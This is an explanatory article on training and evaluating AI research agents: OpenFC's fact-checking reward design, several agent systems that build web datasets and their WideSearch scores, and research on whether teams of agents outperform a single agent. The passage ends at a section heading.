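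### OpenFC: training one model to search, read and stop

*OpenFC* trains a model to control its own search, rather than prompting a general model or adding rules around it. It uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At each step the model writes some reasoning, then searches, visits a page or gives one of the four verdicts. For each visit it states a goal, such as finding Mira's birthplace, and a second model summarises the relevant information on the page. The agent can make up to 30 tool calls per claim. To prevent leakage, it can't open fact-checking sites or pages published after the claim.

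The first stage of training teaches the model to imitate good searches. A 30-billion-parameter research model produced the examples by working through training claims, and GPT-5.1 reviewed each step after the first before it took effect. GPT-5.1 could approve the step or correct it, for example by replacing a redundant query. If the research model had declared the Acme claim supported after finding only the first two passages, GPT-5.1 could have sent it back to deal with Alder. Immediate correction matters because a bad query changes which pages the model sees next.

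GPT-5.1 never saw the correct verdict and couldn't insert one of its own. The researchers then kept only the runs that ended in the correct verdict and used more than three tool calls. That left 4,361 examples, of which only 282 were labeled "not enough evidence".

The second stage is reinforcement learning on claims the model hadn't mastered. The researchers had it try each training claim three times, dropped those it always got right, and balanced the labels, which left 7,483 claims. The model then made eight attempts at each claim, and training made it more likely to repeat what it did in the highest-reward attempts.

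### How the reward works

An attempt earns 1 for the correct verdict, 0.05 for correct formatting and a tool bonus of up to 0.15. At its maximum, the bonus is:

tool bonus = 0.15 × 2^(−⌊(t − t_min) / 2⌋)

Here *t* is the number of tool calls in the attempt, and *t_min* is the lowest number among the correct attempts at the same claim that used more than three calls. The brackets mean rounding down, so the bonus halves with every two calls beyond *t_min*. The bonus can't exceed 0.15, and an attempt with three calls or fewer gets none. If no correct attempt used more than three calls, none of the eight attempts gets a bonus.

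Suppose that three attempts at the Acme claim all reach the right verdict with correct formatting, using three, five and nine calls. The first is too shallow to count, so *t_min* is 5:

| Tool calls | Calculation | Tool bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | too shallow | 0 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.15 × 2^0 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| 9 | 0.15 × 2^(−2) | 0.0375 | 1.0875 |

The shortest attempt earns the least. A simple bonus for fewer calls would have rewarded it most, and the model might have learned to guess after one search. However, the model has a small incentive to make at least four calls even when one would be enough to check the claim, and this kind of unnecessary searching raised FIRE's costs.

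As the formula is written, a wrong attempt can also receive the bonus if another attempt at the same claim succeeded. Its reward would still be at most 0.20, far less than that of any correct attempt.

Training also gives extra weight to claims with the two hard labels, multiplying their effect by 1.5 if the correct verdict is "not enough evidence" and by 1.2 if it is "conflicting evidence". The weights don't change the ranking of the eight attempts, but without them the learning signal from "not enough evidence" claims shrank almost to zero during training. The researchers also excluded tool calls that failed for outside reasons, such as a page timing out, so that the model wasn't penalised for them.

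### Results on six benchmarks

*OpenFC* reports the highest averages of all the systems it compares, 70.39% accuracy and 63.30% macro-F1. The table gives accuracy followed by macro-F1 for OpenFC, for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 with search, and for MiroThink, a 30-billion-parameter research agent:

| Benchmark | OpenFC | GPT-5.4 with search | MiroThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 75.40 / 52.20 | 77.00 / 48.50 | 72.60 / 45.21 |
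| SciFact (science) | 89.89 / 84.79 | 79.26 / 76.15 | 70.74 / 67.86 |
| QuanTemp++ (numbers and dates) | 86.93 / 84.93 | 65.21 / 48.31 | 70.62 / 62.63 |
| ClaimPlus (recent claims) | 65.63 / 62.17 | 66.88 / 66.94 | 58.13 / 50.60 |
| Climate-FEVER (climate) | 47.17 / 39.23 | 45.60 / 30.30 | 47.95 / 35.43 |
| HealthFC (health) | 57.33 / 56.50 | 55.87 / 55.80 | 42.80 / 45.94 |
| **Average** | **70.39 / 63.30** | **64.97 / 54.33** | **60.47 / 51.28** |

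OpenFC's lead over GPT-5.4 in average accuracy comes almost entirely from SciFact and QuanTemp++. It was trained on claims from those two datasets and AVeriTeC, though not on the test claims. On the three benchmarks it hadn't trained on, its average accuracy was 56.7%, against 56.1% for GPT-5.4 with search. Some of the gain on QuanTemp++ may come from learning that dataset's labeling conventions. OpenFC's F1 on conflicting claims there was 75.9, while GPT-5.4's was 15.6.

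OpenFC had the highest accuracy on only two of the six benchmarks and the highest macro-F1 on four. GPT-5.4 without search had the highest accuracy on both climate claims (48.60%) and health claims (61.47%). On HealthFC, answering "not enough evidence" every time would score 56.4%, about a point below OpenFC. On AVeriTeC, OpenFC recognised only 11% of the claims that lacked sufficient evidence.

GPT-5.4 and OpenFC were tested under different conditions. GPT-5.4 used its provider's own search, without the filters that blocked later pages and fact-checking sites for OpenFC, so it may have had an easier task. But OpenFC was trained on thousands of claims from half the benchmarks. Comparisons with two earlier fact-checking systems, ClaimCheck and DEFAME, don't isolate the effect of training either, because both ran on GPT-5.1 with their own procedures. MiroThink is a closer comparison because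 it had the same prompt, tools and budget as OpenFC, but its developers built it for general research. The comparison that best isolates the effect of training is with Qwen3-8B before any of this training. With the same tools, its accuracy averaged 50.60%, rising to 57.73% after the imitation stage and 70.39% after reinforcement learning.

Searching more doesn't explain the gain by itself. Qwen3-8B made 2.28 tool calls per claim before training, 9.92 after the imitation stage, and 9.07 at the end. MiroThink made 17.47 but was less accurate. On QuanTemp++, reinforcement learning also cut the share of exactly repeated queries from 8.27% to 0.19%, which largely solved the repetition problem that FIRE had handled with a stopping rule.

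### Which parts of the training helped

*OpenFC* also reports tests with parts of the training removed. Here are two of the four benchmarks used, again with accuracy followed by macro-F1:

| Training | AVeriTeC | ClaimPlus | Searches per claim | Visits per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, uncorrected examples | 65.80 / 43.14 | 60.00 / 48.95 | 5.08 | 4.81 |
| Imitation, corrected examples | 66.20 / 46.49 | 62.50 / 53.82 | 7.20 | 2.72 |
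| Plus basic reinforcement learning | 71.60 / 37.80 | 52.50 / 35.84 | 5.99 | 2.02 |
| Plus label weights only | 74.00 / 41.37 | 58.75 / 40.88 | 4.33 | 2.11 |
| Plus tool bonus only | 70.60 / 40.68 | 60.00 / 45.13 | 7.61 | 0.59 |
| Plus both (OpenFC) | 75.40 / 52.20 | 65.63 / 62.17 | 6.72 | 2.35 |

GPT-5.1's corrections helped a little on AVeriTeC and more on SciFact, where accuracy rose from 63.30% to 69.15%. Basic reinforcement learning raised AVeriTeC accuracy but lowered macro-F1, probably because the model began to favour the common verdicts. With the tool bonus alone, the model almost stopped opening pages and relied on search snippets. Only the version with both the bonus and the weights beat the imitation stage on macro-F1 for both benchmarks, and the paper doesn't explain why the two work so much better together. Each version was trained only once, and OpenFC's accuracy gain over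 the imitation stage on ClaimPlus is just five of 160 claims.

*From Verdict to Process* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) rewards the steps of a search as well as its outcome. It trains a model that, much like the question ledger, writes up to five questions, searches for an answer to each, and then gives a verdict. The questions and answers are rewarded for how closely they match those of human annotators, and the verdict for being right. With Qwen3-8B on AVeriTeC, accuracy was 70.28% with these rewards and 64.20% when only the verdict was rewarded. The system searched AVeriTeC's evidence store, so its score isn't comparable with OpenFC's 75.40% on the live web. The method needs human-written questions and answers for every training claim, while OpenFC needs only the correct verdict.

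## How do agent teams turn web pages into a dataset?

A fact-checking agent can stop once it has enough evidence for one verdict, but an agent building a dataset has to find every row and fill every column, and the total number of rows is often unknown.

Developers have tried two approaches. In one, agents study a website and write a program that collects the data. In the other, agents search for missing values a few at a time and enter them in a table. The choice depends mostly on where the data is. A conference may list thousands of papers on pages with the same layout, so once agents have worked out that layout, one program can collect all the listings. But the directors of seventy companies are listed on seventy websites. A program written for one site is little use on the next, so agents have to search company by company.

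### Agents that write a program

*AutoData* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) took the programming approach. The system has eight agents and starts from a one-sentence request, such as one for all the papers accepted at the 2017 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. A manager agent decides which of the other seven works next. Those seven form two squads.

The research squad has four agents. A planner breaks the request into steps. A web agent browses the site to learn where the data is and how its pages are laid out. A tool agent runs utilities such as a Google search or a file converter. A blueprint agent combines their findings into a plan for the program. For NeurIPS, this plan might give the address of the list of papers, the links to follow from it, and the part of each paper's page that holds the title, authors and abstract.

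The development squad has three agents. An engineering agent writes the program from the blueprint, a test agent runs and debugs it, and a validation agent writes checks for the collected data. The program can read web pages or call an API, a service that sends data to other programs in a structured form.

This approach is cheap because the language model reads only a few sample pages and an ordinary program reads the rest. But one mistake in the program can affect every row. For example, language-processing conference websites give a paper's track (the part of the conference it belongs to) only inside the title of the proceedings, as in "Volume 1: Long Papers". Ma and colleagues found that AutoData missed or misread these tracks. For baseball statistics, it sometimes wrote a program to read web pages when a well-maintained API offered the same data more reliably. It also can't collect data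 from sites that require a login or from pages that a browser has to build by running scripts.

### Who gets which message

In many multi-agent systems, every agent receives every message. This takes a lot of compute because a language model processes its whole context each time it acts, and irrelevant messages can also cause it to make mistakes.

AutoData instead sends each message only to the agents that need it. The planner's messages go to the web, tool and blueprint agents and the manager. The engineering and validation agents both need the blueprint, so both receive it. Ma and colleagues describe the pattern as an oriented hypergraph, a network in which a single link can join more than two points. Here, each link runs from one sender to a group of recipients. Each agent also writes its messages in a fixed format, so the next agent doesn't have to extract the important details from free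 text.

The code of a single web page can be far longer than the messages agents write to each other, so the system handles large files separately. When the web agent finds a page that would help the engineering agent, the system saves the file in a local cache and sends the other agents a short message with its ID. An agent that needs the file can then open it.

To see which parts mattered, Ma and colleagues removed them one at a time:

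- Without the planner, tool and blueprint agents, the system cost less but collected worse data. The same happened without the test and validation agents.
- When every agent received every message, with no fixed formats and no cache, the data got noticeably worse and the cost went up.
- Removing only the fixed formats also made the data worse.
- Removing only the cache hardly changed the quality of the data but made the system much more expensive.

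The cache therefore seems only to save money, while the choice of recipients and the message formats probably also help the agents work better.

### AutoData against people and other agents

Ma and colleagues also built a test called Instruct2DS. It has 234 requests: 81 for conference papers, 81 for daily share prices and 72 for basketball and baseball statistics. The researchers had collected and checked all this data themselves, so they could compare a system's output with the correct dataset, cell by cell. The table gives the F1 for each subject:

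| Who collected the data | Papers | Share prices | Sports | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoData | 91.9 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 5.6 | $0.57 |
| Experts writing their own programs | 85.6 | 91.7 | 89.5 | 187.0 | not given |
| Cursor, a coding assistant | 84.4 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 71.6 | not given |
| Cline, a coding assistant | 83.5 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 83.3 | not given |
| Manus, a general agent | 69.3 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 15.4 | $2.49 |
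| OpenManus, a general agent | 67.4 | 79.8 | 85.7 | 6.8 | $1.08 |

These are the agents and assistants of early 2025, and AutoData itself ran on GPT-4o, so the ranking may not hold for today's systems.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. To save money and labour, the three experts and Manus worked on only a subset of the requests. The minutes count from receiving the request to starting the collection, so they exclude the programs' running time. The experts wrote programs rather than copying data by hand. AutoData clearly beat them on papers, where their programs found 80.8% of the correct cells, but led by only 0.6 points on sports.

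AutoData's lead over other systems also nearly disappeared on an older test that uses saved pages from 80 websites. Each system saw three sample pages, wrote a program, and ran it on the rest. AutoData's F1 was 89.3, compared with 89.2 for Manus and 88.7 for AutoScraper, a system that writes programs for reading web pages. This suggests that AutoData's advantage comes mostly from finding the right source and planning the collection, which the saved pages make unnecessary.

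AutoData did nearly as well with a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini. It scored 87.0, 95.8 and 88.2 on the three subjects, and the cost fell to about one cent. However, the two models may not have worked on the same requests. The paper describes this as a test on one request per template (a sentence with blanks for details such as the conference and year), but the GPT-4o figures are identical to those from the full test.

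### The picture-book dataset

The most practical test came from education researchers, who wanted a dataset of every book in Miami University's Children's Picture Book Database. The website has a short description of each book and lets teachers search by topic. Ma and colleagues had AutoData and Manus collect the books and then drew 500 entries at random from each result. Three people judged every entry, and the majority decided:

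| | AutoData | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Values match the website | 89.6% | 63.9% |
| Entry has all the details on the website | 98.1% | 79.8% |
| Unwanted duplication | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Cost | $0.91 | $1.86 |

The second row covers only missing details, because the judges looked only at entries the system had returned. A system that collected half the books could still score 100%. Missing books could matter more than a few wrong details to the education researchers, who hope to spot themes that few picture books cover.

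One test did measure missing entries. The systems had to collect every reference in five survey papers, and two researchers compiled the correct lists by hand. AutoData found 88.5% of the references, and Manus found 61.5%.

### WideSearch: 200 questions answered with tables

A program works best when the data is in one place. The usual test for requests that require many sites is *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is built from real user queries. It has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, each with a schema. One asks for the minimum grades that master's programmes in civil engineering require at the Ivy League universities and Australia's Group of Eight. Another asks for the date, name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, and its correct answer has 533 rows.

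The questions are difficult because they require so many facts, not because any one fact is hard to find. The English questions need 939 cells on average and the Chinese ones 2,001. On a sample of 100 questions, people took an average of 2.33 hours and consulted 44 web pages per question. Wong and colleagues dropped any question that a model could answer fully from memory, that took a person less than ten minutes, or that needed fewer than ten pages. They also chose questions whose answers don't change over time.

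A scoring program matches rows in the system's table to rows in the correct table, using one or more key columns, such as the date of a concert. It then compares the cells in each pair of rows. Depending on the column, it requires an exact match, allows small differences in numbers or date formats, or asks a language model whether two entries mean the same thing. Its verdicts agreed with human experts' about 98% of the time. A table gets zero if the program can't read it or if it has the wrong columns.

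Item F1 scores each cell as a separate answer. Row F1 scores each row as one answer, which is correct only if every cell in it is right. The success rate is the share of questions for which the whole table is correct.

Suppose that a system has to list the directors of a company called Acme and returns four rows of five cells, with two mistakes:

| Company | Director | Role | Joined | Committee |
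|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | Osei | Chair | 2016 | Audit |
| Acme | Lind | Member | 2019 (wrong) | Pay |
| Acme | Marsh | Member | 2021 | Audit |
| Acme | Ruiz | Member | 2022 | Pay (wrong) |

Eighteen of the 20 cells (90%) are correct, but only two of the four rows (50%) are entirely correct. If both mistakes had been in Lind's row, three rows (75%) would have been correct. The row score therefore depends on how the errors are spread across rows as well as how many there are.

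Now suppose Acme has a fifth director, whom the system missed. The correct table has 25 cells, so the system's item recall is 18/25, or 72%, and its item F1 falls from 90 to 80. Its row recall is 2/5, so its row F1 falls from 50 to 44.

### What the mid-2025 systems scored

Wong and colleagues gave each model a search tool and a page reader, then tested it alone and as the head of a simple team. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best item F1 of any single agent, 57.9, with a row F1 of 31.7. When it led a team, it scored 62.2 and 38.5. No system got more than 5.1% of the tables completely right.

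Producing a perfect table is hard. Ten people also tried two questions each, with no time limit and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. They got 20% of the tables perfect, with an item F1 of 82.4 and a row F1 of 69.2.

The models' recall was well below their precision, so missing entries were a bigger problem than wrong ones. Some models overlooked part of the question when dividing it into searches. Some gave up after one failed search and either answered with whatever they had or filled the gaps incorrectly from memory. Others found the right page but misread it.

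Much of the difficulty is producing a complete table. Wong and colleagues had Kimi K2 try every question 128 times and kept its best attempt at each. Its item F1 rose to nearly 80, but it produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of the questions.

### SearchOS keeps the record outside the agents

An agent working through hundreds of cells can lose track of what it has found, especially when its only record is its own long context. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) moves that record into a shared database. An orchestrator designs the schema and divides up the work. Explore agents look for candidate rows and good sources, search agents fill in cells, and an optional writer turns the result into a report. Up to eight agents work at once, coordinating through the database instead of talking to each other, and each sees only the part that concerns its task.

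The schema can be one table or several linked ones. For the request about the boards of information-technology companies, it might have a table of companies and a table of directors, linked by company name. Each company's details then appear only once, which saves searches and prevents rows from contradicting each other.

The task list records each task's cells to fill, its priority, the tasks that must finish before it, the agent working on it and the number of attempts so far. For example, "Find Acme's directors" has to finish before "find the year each Acme director joined". The system rejects a new task if another agent is already working on the same cells, and closes a task if its cells have already been filled.

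**Evidence graph.** The graph stores each finding as a separate entry with its value, web address, supporting passage, place in the schema and confidence score. Links between entries show whether one supports, conflicts with or refines another. If Acme's website gives 2019 as the year Lind joined and a news article gives 2018, the graph keeps both, links them as conflicting and flags the cell. To pick a value for the table, the system first compares how directly the evidence is tied to a passage, then how well it fits the column, and finally its confidence score, adjusted for the authority of the source. Authority therefore matters only when findings tie on the first two comparisons. Rejected findings stay in the graph so that someone can check them later.

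**Coverage.** The system measures its progress with this formula:

coverage = filled cells / (known cells + columns of tables that have no rows yet)

Suppose the agents have found four companies and filled nine of the 12 cells in the three-column company table. The directors table has five columns and no rows, so it counts as five empty cells. Coverage is 9 / (12 + 5), or 53%. Without those five cells, coverage would be 75%, and it would reach 100% once the company table was full, even if the agents had found no directors.

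Coverage can also fall as the agents collect more data. If they find the names and companies of ten directors, the new table adds 50 cells, 20 of them filled, and coverage drops to 29 / 62, or 47%.

The formula counts only rows the agents have already identified, so a table can reach 100% coverage and still be missing half its rows. In one run, the task was to list all of Michael Phelps's individual medals at the Olympics and the World Aquatics Championships. Coverage reached 100% with 16 rows, but the agents' reports implied about 31 medals. The orchestrator detected the difference, sent agents back to search, and ended up with 35 rows. The final table still had an item F1 of 80.1 and a row F1 of only 28.2, presumably because many rows had one wrong or missing cell.

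**Failure memory** is a list of what didn't work, such as queries that found nothing useful and pages that wouldn't open, with advice on what to do instead. Each time another agent fails the same way, the system raises the failure count and strengthens the warning. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, two publishers' websites kept blocking the agents during a search for journal articles. The agents switched to open databases of academic papers. When these ran out, the system left the remaining cells empty instead of guessing, and the table scored 93.8 on both measures.

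### A value counts only if it has a passage

When an agent in SearchOS opens a page, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, picks out candidate values and their supporting passages instead of the agent. A program adds a candidate to the evidence graph only if the value belongs in a particular cell of the schema and the program can find its passage on the page.

This rule should stop most invented values, and it automatically records each cell's source. It can't show that the page is right, and the small model could still pair a genuine passage with the wrong value, such as the year Lind joined a different board. The orchestrator can also bypass the rule by entering values directly when it adds rows to a table.

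The system also checks in the background whether coverage or the number of findings is growing. If neither has grown for a while, it treats the agent as stuck and can tell it to change strategy or stop. It also tracks how much of their allowed steps, searches and time the agents have used. Each run can last up to 30 minutes.

### SearchOS's scores

SearchOS reached an item F1 of 80.3 and a row F1 of 56.5 on WideSearch, with GLM-5 as its main model. Zhang and colleagues ran each question three times and kept the best result. Someone with a real request couldn't do this, because picking the best table requires knowing the correct answer.

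A single agent scored 72.9 and 50.9 under the same best-of-three rule, and a single agent that wrote a plan first scored 75.2 and 52.2. The values SearchOS found were only slightly more accurate than the plain single agent's (83.9% precision against 82.9%), but it found more of the values it needed (79.7% recall against 70.2%). Recall is the main thing a shared record of gaps should improve.

Some of SearchOS's gain comes from its library of 280 ready-made "skills", which include search advice and small programs for particular websites. One program looks up a state's senators on the US Senate's site, so the agent doesn't have to navigate the pages. Without the library, SearchOS scored 78.3 and 53.1, only 2.2 points ahead of the single agent on rows. The library also cut the time per question by 37%. These programs resemble the ones AutoData writes, but people or agents prepare them in advance,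 and SearchOS can use them for some cells while searching for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how the orchestrator hands out work. In the batch version, it gives out a group of tasks and waits for all of them to finish. In the continuous version, it gives each agent a new task as soon as the agent is free. They ran both versions three times on the same ten questions:

| | Batch | Continuous |
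|---|---|---|
| Average time | 629 seconds | 476 seconds |
| Share of agent slots in use | 34.6% | 41.7% |
| Model calls | 341 | 297 |
| Item F1 | 79.7 | 86.8 |

The speedup is convincing because the typical question was answered about 30% faster in all three rounds. The accuracy gain is less certain because the median improvement was 15 points in one round but only about two in each of the others. Even with continuous scheduling, more than half of the agent slots were idle on average, perhaps because many tasks had to wait for others to finish.

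In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 40 questions that could fit either one table or several and had GPT-5.5 write both kinds of schema in advance. The item F1 was 47.9 with a fixed single table and 58.3 with several fixed tables. It was 70.6 when SearchOS designed its own schema, even though SearchOS chose a single table for 35 of the 40 questions. The number of tables therefore can't explain most of that gain. A likelier reason is that the explore agents look at the sources first, so the orchestrator can design the schema around the rows that exist.

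In one example, a team of agents answered a question about Spotify's most popular songs of 2024. An explore agent first found the official global and US top-ten lists. The orchestrator then created a table with 20 rows and filled in the chart and rank for each, which brought coverage to 25%. Four agents each looked up the singers, writers, producers and release dates for five songs. The run took six minutes and scored 97.5 on items and 85.0 on rows.

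### Three similar systems

Three other systems from 2026 also keep the record outside the agents, but they divide the work differently.

*Table-as-Search* (Lan, Henry and colleagues, 2026) has the simplest design. A planner creates a database table whose empty cells serve as the to-do list. At each step, it sends helper agents to find more rows or fill empty cells. With Claude Sonnet 4, this design reached an item F1 of 60.5, compared with 56.6 for an ordinary team, and improved both precision and recall. The planner matters more than its helpers. On a smaller set of questions, replacing a strong planner with a weak one cut item F1 from 48.0 to 22.9, while replacing strong helpers with weak ones cut it from 57.8 to 45.0.

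*A-MapReduce* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method for processing large amounts of data on many computers. The manager lists the rows it needs and writes one instruction with blanks, such as "find the net worth of [person] in [year]". It fills in the blanks for each row, splits the tasks into batches, gives each batch to an agent, and merges the results. The system also stores which batch sizes worked on similar questions. For a question about the ten richest people in each year from 2019 to 2024, it at first used 60 agents, one per row. With its memory switched on, it used six, one per year, because the ten people on a year's list often appear on the same page. The cost fell from $1.56 to $1.20, and the item F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.79.

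A-MapReduce was also tested on DeepWideSearch, a harder benchmark that combines this kind of broad collection with searches that need several steps of reasoning. It scored 42.1 on items and 26.4 on rows, ahead of the other systems compared, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 32.1 and 15.4. It got 4.4% of the tables perfect. It identified the core entity correctly 79% of the time, so most of its errors came later, in completing the table.

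*Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared document in which each agent writes only in its own section but can read the others, so it can copy a useful source or skip something already found. Before the WideSearch test, the system practises on 20 questions with known answers and writes itself instructions for dividing up similar ones. Without these instructions, the success rate fell from 38.5% to 7.0% and the item F1 from 80.1 to 62.9. But the researchers made the practice questions by changing details of WideSearch's own questions, such as the number of entities or the time range, so the instructions may suit WideSearch unusually well. The gain on an unfamiliar kind of request could be much smaller.

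The next table compares the scores these researchers reported for their own systems with the scores that Zhang and colleagues obtained. Each cell gives item F1 followed by row F1:

| System | Developers' own test, average of four runs | Zhang and colleagues' test, best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | not applicable | 72.9 / 50.9 |
| Table-as-Search | 60.5 / 36.7 | 75.4 / 52.7 |
| A-MapReduce | 67.8 / 45.2 | 76.0 / 51.4 |
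| Web2BigTable | 80.1 / 63.5 | 73.8 / 54.5 |
| SearchOS | not reported | 80.3 / 56.5 |

The teams' ranking depends on who ran the test. By its developers' figures, Web2BigTable builds more correct rows than SearchOS, using its average over runs rather than its best run. In the other test, it ranks last of the four teams on items but second on rows.

Reporting the best run also inflates some systems' scores more than others. The best of four runs was 2.4 points above the average on items for Web2BigTable and 7.2 points above it for A-MapReduce. The underlying models differ too. Table-as-Search ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in its developers' test, which probably accounts for much of its low score there. All four designs beat a single agent in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but for three of them the gain on items was only 0.9 to 3.1 points.

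### The way an agent reads pages

How agents read web pages can matter as much as how a team divides its work. Kim, Kim and colleagues (*WEB$HELL*, October 2026) gave one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, four ways of using the web. Its item F1 on WideSearch ranged from 66.0 with a text-based browser to 78.2 with their own design.

Their program converts each page into labelled pieces, such as paragraphs, tables, links and buttons, and gives each piece an address and references to related pieces. It saves the converted pages so the agent can search them and return to a particular table without rereading the whole page. For a question about award winners in five football leagues, a rival method that saved pages as plain text showed the agent "Premier League" without the season's results, so the agent had to run more searches. The new method showed the league with links to the season's data.

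The score of 78.2 is close to SearchOS's 80.3, but the models and test conditions differed, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better. Kim and colleagues also blocked the web pages that contain the correct WideSearch tables to prevent leakage.

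## Does a team of agents do better than a single one?

Most of the table-building teams did only slightly better than a single agent in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Teams also do more work, because their members exchange messages as well as read web pages. Part of their lead may come from this extra work, and researchers disagree about how much.

### Four ways to arrange a team

Suppose three agents have to list the directors of several technology companies. They could work in any of these ways:

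- *Independent agents* have no contact with each other, and a program joins their answers at the end.
- *An orchestrator with workers*: the orchestrator gives each worker a few companies, reads the results and can send a worker out again.
- *Peers* have nobody in charge. Each agent sends its findings to the others, and after a few rounds they settle on one list.
- *Debaters* criticise each other's answers, sometimes from assigned sides, and a judge often makes the final decision.

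Some arrangements need far more communication than others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT measured this on six kinds of task. On average, one agent took 7.2 turns per task, three independent agents took 11.4, three peers took 26.1, and an orchestrator with three workers took 27.7. A hybrid, in which the workers also messaged each other, took 44.3. One way to limit communication is AutoData's rule of sending each message only to the agents that need it.

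### The case for teams

Anthropic's research system uses an orchestrator-worker design, in which a lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents at once, and decides from their reports whether to start more. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system scored 90.2% higher on an internal research test than Opus 4 working alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic's post doesn't give the underlying scores, so it could mean a rise from 40 to 76 or from 10 to 19.

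When asked for the board members of technology companies, the team found the right answers, while the single agent searched for one thing after another and failed. One reason is that a model can hold only a limited amount of text in its context. The limit in Anthropic's system is 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which the pages of seventy companies could easily exceed. In the team, each subagent reads pages in its own context and sends back only a short report. Searching in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex requests.

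Anthropic's single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It concludes that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". If so, a single agent that used as many tokens might have done as well, provided that its context could hold everything.

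### Why one agent should win on an equal budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes before it answers. They expected the single agent to do better, based on an argument from information theory.

Imagine that one agent has read all the evidence and a second agent has only the first one's summary. The first agent wrote the summary from the evidence, so the summary can't contain any information about the right answer that the evidence lacks. This is the data processing inequality:

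I(answer; evidence) ≥ I(answer; summary)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The agent with the full evidence can always do at least as well, because it could write the same summary and make the same decision. In the bus example, a worker's summary might leave out the footnote explaining that most of Alder's buses didn't run in 2020, and the judge would never see it.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context and that the team has no evidence the single agent lacks. Web search often breaks the second assumption, because workers who open different pages bring in evidence that one agent might never have reached. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when a single agent uses its context badly, for example because the text is long or noisy, or when the team uses more compute.

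They tested this on questions that require several linked facts, using four models and five team designs, without search tools. The table gives average accuracy for the single agent and three of the teams. In the sequential team, each agent does one step and passes a message to the next. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
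|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, since the models hardly reason with so few. The single agent was ahead at 1,000 tokens, and debate and the ensemble had almost caught up at 10,000.

Tran and Kiela also deliberately corrupted the context, using one model, Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the sequential team clearly beat the single agent, but at 30% the single agent was still ahead. Adding sentences that were on topic but irrelevant, which is closer to what a web search returns, hurt both systems, and the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

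The two kinds of system also made different mistakes. On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team got 72 right that the single agent missed, and the single agent got 124 right that the team missed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but it also drifted away from the question. In 23 cases, it wrote the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

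### Teams with tools and a fixed budget

Kim and colleagues let their agents use tools, but they also matched the total reasoning tokens of teams and single agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and each team's relative change from it:

| Task | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers |
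|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Teams did best on the financial questions, which divide easily because one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations. In the Minecraft test, each step in making an object depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three moves, while a team had one agent research a recipe that anyone could look up instantly and another check an inventory that all of them could see.

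Web browsing, the closest of these to fact-checking, fell in between. The 9.2% gain for peers is relative. Their score rose from 31.8% to 34.7%, or about three more right answers per hundred questions. With three newer models, the best team scored between 48% and 50%, compared with 34% to 45% for a single agent. But the best arrangement differed between models, and choosing it after seeing the scores overstates the advantage of teams.

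The experiment's token budget averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, so three agents sharing it equally would get 1,600 each. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether dividing a small, fixed amount of work helps, but it can't test Anthropic's main argument, that a team can use more text than fits in a single agent's context window.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to all 260 results and concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes to fix, while coordinating the team takes just as much work.

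The evidence for the exact figure is weak. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports that the term behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Yang and Shi also tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. A team of agents led by an orchestrator scored 28 points lower than a single agent on average, and 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. However, the orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the tools its database agent used, which may explain part of the loss.

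For table building, the rule's result also depends on how one measures success. The single agent tested by Zhang and colleagues scored well above 45 on item F1, which suggests that a team won't help. But the systems in the original WideSearch tests got almost no tables completely right, and by that measure the rule suggests that a team will help.

### What "error amplification" means

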